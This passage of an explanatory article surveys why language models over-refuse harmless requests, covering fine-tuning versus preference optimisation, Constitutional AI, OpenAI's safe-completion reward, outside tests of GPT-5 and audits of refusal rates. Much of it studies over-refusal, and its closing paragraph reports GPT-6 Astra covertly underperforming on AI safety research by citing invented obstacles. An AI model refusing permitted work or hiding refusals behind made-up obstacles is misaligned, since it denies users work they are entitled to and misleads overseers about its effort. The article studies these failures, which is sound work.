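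To test this explanation, they added a stage before SFT that trained the model to represent the two types of prompt differently. The 7B Qwen model then answered 71 per cent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, up from 34 per cent, while the share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell only from 95 to 94 per cent. When they instead added the same harmless prompts to the SFT data, the model answered only 53 per cent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The result supports their account, although the extra stage changed much else in the model, including its scores on some knowledge tests.

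Chen and colleagues found another reason why refusals might spread so readily. In Llama 2-Chat 7B, the gradients from different harmful examples pointed in similar directions, probably because refusals sound alike, so their effects added up. Ordinary examples had more varied gradients, which would partly cancel out. The gradients from harmful examples were also more similar to the gradient for refusing a harmless request that resembled a harmful one than to the gradient for answering it.

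### Refusals by base models

Some base models refuse harmful requests before any tuning. On 100 harmful instructions, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48 per cent on average, while the chatbots built on them refused 90 per cent. The count included only replies that began with a typical refusal phrase, so the true rates may be higher.

Chat data in pretraining could explain part of this. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT's refusals had spread across the web. Alibaba may also have used its own tuned models to prepare Qwen 1.5's pretraining data, as it did for later versions. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, which would have left fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests.

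LLaMA 1 also refused about half the requests, but its refusals are harder to explain in this way because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. They were short and blunt, and many were claims not to understand or not to know how to help, which are common on forums. Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA 1, gave long moral explanations instead. LLaMA 1 also produced a lot of nonsense, so some of its refusals may have been accidental.

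Pythia 12B, a base model with publicly documented training data, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as "User" and "Assistant", but refused all of them when an introduction described a helpful and polite assistant. This fits the earlier account of base models as predictors of documents, since a polite assistant in a transcript is likely to decline a harmful request.

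Tuning thus often strengthens the base model's existing tendency to refuse, makes refusal the default and changes its wording. Tuning still accounts for a large part of the final refusal rate, and in some models for most of it. The Qwen2.5 base model that Lu and colleagues tracked, for example, rejected few harmful prompts at the start of SFT. The tests on base models used harmful requests, so they don't show whether over-refusal begins in pretraining.

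### Separating SFT from preference optimisation

The two kinds of training treat uncertainty differently. Suppose a model can't tell certain prompts apart, and 40 per cent of them are harmful. SFT on correct replies would teach it to refuse these prompts 40 per cent of the time, because that is the share of refusals in the examples.

Now suppose the reward for refusing is 3 points higher than for answering when the prompt is harmful, and 1 point lower when it is harmless. The average reward for refusing is then higher by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of refusing by e⁶, or about 403, and the model refuses 99.6 per cent of the time. But if refusing a harmless prompt lowers the reward by 3 points instead of 1, the average difference becomes −0.6, and the refusal rate drops to 0.2 per cent. Preference optimisation can therefore create over-refusal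 or remove it, depending on how heavily the labels penalise unhelpful replies. Meta's rule for tagged prompts made this penalty small.

Anthropic's early assistants became too cautious during RLHF, whereas Tülu 3's 8B model improved slightly on XSTest after SFT. The XSTest score also covers unsafe prompts, so it doesn't measure over-refusal alone.

The evidence for Llama 2-Chat itself is indirect. An early SFT version wrote a scam email on request, while the final RLHF version refused and lectured the user about honesty. This is one example, and the two versions differed in more than the RLHF stage. Meta also compared a checkpoint trained on adversarial prompts during RLHF with one that was not. The first had higher safety scores and similar helpfulness scores, but Meta did not report false refusals for either.

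Xue and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same version of Llama 3 with either SFT or reinforcement learning, using Alpaca as the harmless data in both cases. The reinforcement learning used a rule that checked whether a reply was harmful. The table shows how often the model refused harmless prompts.

| Harmless prompts | Before | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general requests) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 6.7% |
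| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless set | 10% | 96% | 67% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's responses to ordinary requests, but it led to nearly as many refusals as SFT on the prompts that looked most dangerous. The reward came from a fixed rule instead of human preferences, so we can't use the result to predict exactly what RLHF would do. But it does show that a model can seem normal in everyday use and still refuse almost every harmless request of a certain kind.

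SFT can also reduce over-refusal when the examples include harmless prompts that look suspicious. Chen and colleagues gave Llama 2-Chat 7B further SFT on 500 examples, of which 200 had harmful prompts, 200 had ordinary prompts and 100 had harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. The share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts the model answered rose from 26 to 66 per cent. On CoCoNot, a test whose prompts were not in the training data, it rose from 72 to 88 per cent. The model's safety score stayed at 96 per cent on one set of harmful prompts and fell from 99.8 to 97.9 per cent on another.

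## GPT-5 and the replacement of flat refusals

Anthropic's early assistant learned to dodge sensitive questions because crowd workers rewarded evasive answers. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In December 2022 the company published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes a method for training an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why. The method replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgements, based on a short list of written principles.

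### Criticism, revision and AI labels

The method starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify what was harmful in its reply and to rewrite the reply. In the new version, the model described hacking as an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

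They collected four such revisions per prompt for 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each revision. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful replies.

Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. A separate model chose between them, answering A or B, according to a principle such as picking what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities it gave the two letters became the label. Bai and colleagues combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning.

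Using probabilities as labels limits how far apart the reward model scores two replies. As with human labels, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores equals the logarithm of the odds. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100 per cent. At 99 per cent, the best gap is 4.6. The researchers restricted the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which reduces the best gap to at most 0.41. Without the restriction, the trained assistant gave more extreme replies.

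Bai and colleagues describe the finished assistant as "virtually never evasive". Crowd workers also judged it more harmless than an assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But this doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones, because the instructions to workers had changed. The workers who produced the human labels had picked the less harmful reply, whereas in the new tests the researchers told workers to prefer an explanation over an evasion when both were equally harmless. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have reduced evasiveness just as well.

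Too much training produced a different kind of stock reply. Some models scolded users, and others assured them that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. A practical advantage of written principles is that a developer can change a sentence and have a model relabel the data without hiring anyone.

### From judging requests to judging replies

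OpenAI's models still learned to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a failure of this approach in which the response of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 depended on the wording of the request, as in over-refusal. When asked in technical language for the electrical settings needed to light a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 supplied them in full, but it refused in one sentence when asked for the same information more bluntly.

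The firework question is dual-use: its answer could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completion, a method that assesses the content of the reply. GPT-5 declined to give the firework settings and explained why. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

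Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request with the written policy for the request's category, such as privacy, and an instruction to consult the policy. OpenAI keeps the model's reasoning and answer as a training example but removes the policy from the prompt, so the model being trained has to learn to recall the policy. The examples include full answers, general answers that leave out dangerous detail, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives.

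OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old version, the model was supposed to refuse requests that appeared to seek advice or instructions. The test is now whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not usable instructions. Stated intent still matters. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

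### A reward that multiplies two scores

In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores a reply's helpfulness, h, and another its safety, s. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

A reply that follows the policy has s = 1, one that severely violates it has s = 0, and one with minor violations falls in between. A reply can get a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering relevant alternatives.

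The table applies this to four possible replies to a dual-use request, using invented scores. The last column shows the reward when only safety counts, as in the rule Meta used for risky prompts in Llama 2-Chat.

| Reply | h | s | h × s | Safety only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| General answer with alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
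| Detailed answer, minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.7 |

Under Meta's rule, a flat refusal earns the same reward as a useful general answer. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores instead gives the general answer six times the reward of the refusal, and a reply with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. The model also has less need to infer who is asking, because the general answer is safe to give to either a student or a bomb-maker.

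The last row shows a weakness in the reward. A detailed answer that slightly violates the policy can score higher than one that complies, if the violation makes it much more useful.

Neither score comes from a person choosing between two replies. Human judgement enters mainly through the text of the policy, as it did through Anthropic's principles. OpenAI had already moved in this direction with GPT-4. According to *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's shorter account of the method, the company used "Rule-Based Rewards" to balance helpfulness and safety in that model. The rewards split a policy into clauses and gave feedback on each.

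### OpenAI's own tests

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and differed only in the type of safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in many other ways. Each model wrote four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Automatic graders checked the replies against the policy, rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and sorted the prompts by intent.

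| Type of request | Safety, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness of safe replies, controlled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | 9 points higher | Slightly higher |
| Harmful | Similar | 10 points higher | More than 1 point higher |

The controlled pair is better evidence for the method than the comparison with o3, but it supports a narrower claim. Safe completion made replies to dual-use requests safer but did not make replies to harmful requests safer overall. For harmful requests about illegal activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly mild, as we would expect from a reward that penalises small violations only lightly.

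The large gain in helpfulness on harmful requests comes partly from the rating scale, which gives a flat refusal 1, a refusal with safety advice 2, and a refusal with concrete alternatives 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two without giving users any of what they asked for. The gain was small on harmless requests, where over-refusal occurs. For these requests too, the paper measures helpfulness rather than how often each model refused.

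In a separate test of 620 prompts on dangerous biology, including some harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, the models from the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Graders rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

OpenAI also recruited people to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing its policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe and 87 per cent of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. The results for GPT-5 and o3 were similar. These ratings are a useful check on the automatic graders, although OpenAI chose the reviewers, the prompts and the questions.

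### An outside test of GPT-5

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reached a less favourable conclusion. It sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, as Quinn reported. It judged 63 of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. If we treat the replies as two separate samples, chance could produce a gap of that size.

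According to Futurism, GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note, while GPT-5 offered to help "in a safe and creative way". GPT-5 also listed common methods of self-harm, whereas GPT-4o told the user to get help. A model that looks for a safe way to help will sometimes partly answer a request that an outsider would want it to refuse, so test results depend on whose standard the graders apply.

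The CCDH's results don't directly contradict OpenAI's, because the two organisations used different prompts and compared GPT-5 with different predecessors. OpenAI replied that the study did not cover an update from early October 2025. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on that update and, by its own figures, had 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations.

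A developer could instead improve how a model refuses without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to do this by steering the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### An audit of 21 open models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 tuned open-weight models on four sets of English prompts, collecting more than 7.1 million replies. Two LLM judges labelled each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts to which a model gave an unsafe answer. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

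| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.38% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Mistral had the lowest over-refusal rate of all the models, and Airavata, an Indian model, had the highest. Qwen2.5 did well on both over-refusal and safety. Airavata also did badly on safety, so frequent refusal doesn't guarantee safety.

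Across all the models, the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that over-refusal is essentially useless for predicting harmful compliance. But this result depends heavily on Airavata. If we leave that model out and recalculate from their published OR-Bench rates, the correlation is about −0.38. With so few models, that could still be chance, but it suggests a trade-off.

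They also argue that refusal habits stay stable within a model family, but their own figures for Llama fit this poorly. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 11.12 per cent in Llama 3 8B to 3.67 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B, while harmful compliance rose from 0.30 to 4.36 per cent.

Over-refusal also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. On another test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B declined to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud of their Jewish heritage.

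The over-refusal figures are more reliable than those for harmful compliance. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. One author checked 50 cases where the judges had disagreed, and reported agreeing with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. These counts add up to more than 50, so they can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in every case.

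Refusal rates also depend on how difficult the prompts are. Llama 2-Chat 7B refused about a tenth of the harmless prompts in this audit, but Chen and colleagues found that it failed to answer nearly three quarters of the hardest ones in OR-Bench. The audit includes no proprietary models, and its open models are old by 2026 standards.

### Current models and their specifications

Most published evidence on the leading proprietary models comes from their developers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported the following results in the Claude Opus 5 system card, the safety report that accompanied the model's release. The test prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. "API" means the model without a system prompt, and "app" means claude.ai, where Anthropic adds one.

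| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, API | The same, app | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

By this measure, over-refusal is now rare, even on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's reviewers also found that Opus 5 more often discussed why a request was a problem instead of flatly declining it. Sometimes these explanations were themselves a problem. When the model refused to help with a fake social media campaign, it could explain enough for the user to anticipate how platforms detect one.

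The table leaves out the separate classifiers that screen conversations in Anthropic's products. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless uses as a precaution, though less often than those for Fable 5 had at launch. Users may therefore see far more refusals than the model alone would produce.

Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that Google reported better refusal scores for its newest model, but complains that many numbers in the safety report lack the explanation needed to interpret them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) offers an outside alternative, an index that combines four public tests of refusal and helpfulness with one of its own, which checks whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. A combined index makes models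 easier to rank but can hide which of the two errors a model makes.

Developers also publish general specifications of how they want their models to behave. The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five core values, including minimising harm and supporting people's agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi observes that these values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue.

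The same problem affects any reward based on a written policy. If the policy doesn't settle a borderline case, the grader has to decide, and the model learns the grader's decision. Outsiders can read the Model Spec but not the detailed content policies that OpenAI uses to score safe completions.

### Whether the two errors must trade off

A simple model shows when a trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose a chatbot gives each request a suspicion score and refuses anything above a threshold. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on 2 for harmful ones.

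| Centre for harmful requests | Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Both errors can fall only if the chatbot gets better at telling the requests apart, as in the last row.

For every model in Anthropic's table, the app setting produced fewer harmful replies and more needless refusals than the API. The system prompt probably acts much like a lower threshold for refusing, although the two settings can also differ in whether the model reasons before it replies. Anthropic reported a similar pattern between model generations in June 2026. On cybersecurity tests in its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.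 Yet through the API, Fable 5 made fewer errors of both kinds than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, so a better model can partly avoid the trade-off.

Whether a stricter setting is worthwhile also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 100 of 10,000 sensitive requests are harmful, then at Fable 5's rates, moving from the API to the app would prevent about 1.6 harmful replies and add about 48 needless refusals.

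Safe completion avoids part of the problem because the model can give a limited answer when it isn't sure what the user wants. The controlled comparison supports this, since the change in training made replies to dual-use requests both safer and slightly more helpful. The evidence is weaker for plainly harmful requests, where the gain was mostly in how the model refused.

A badly designed grader can also teach a model to hide its refusals. Inc. Russia reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held back on some AI safety research, citing invented obstacles instead of openly declining. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist in safety tasks, compared with 16 per cent in general-capability tasks. OpenAI found a grader that had favoured concealed refusals over open ones, and suspected that safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. A test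 that counts only open refusals would miss these cases.
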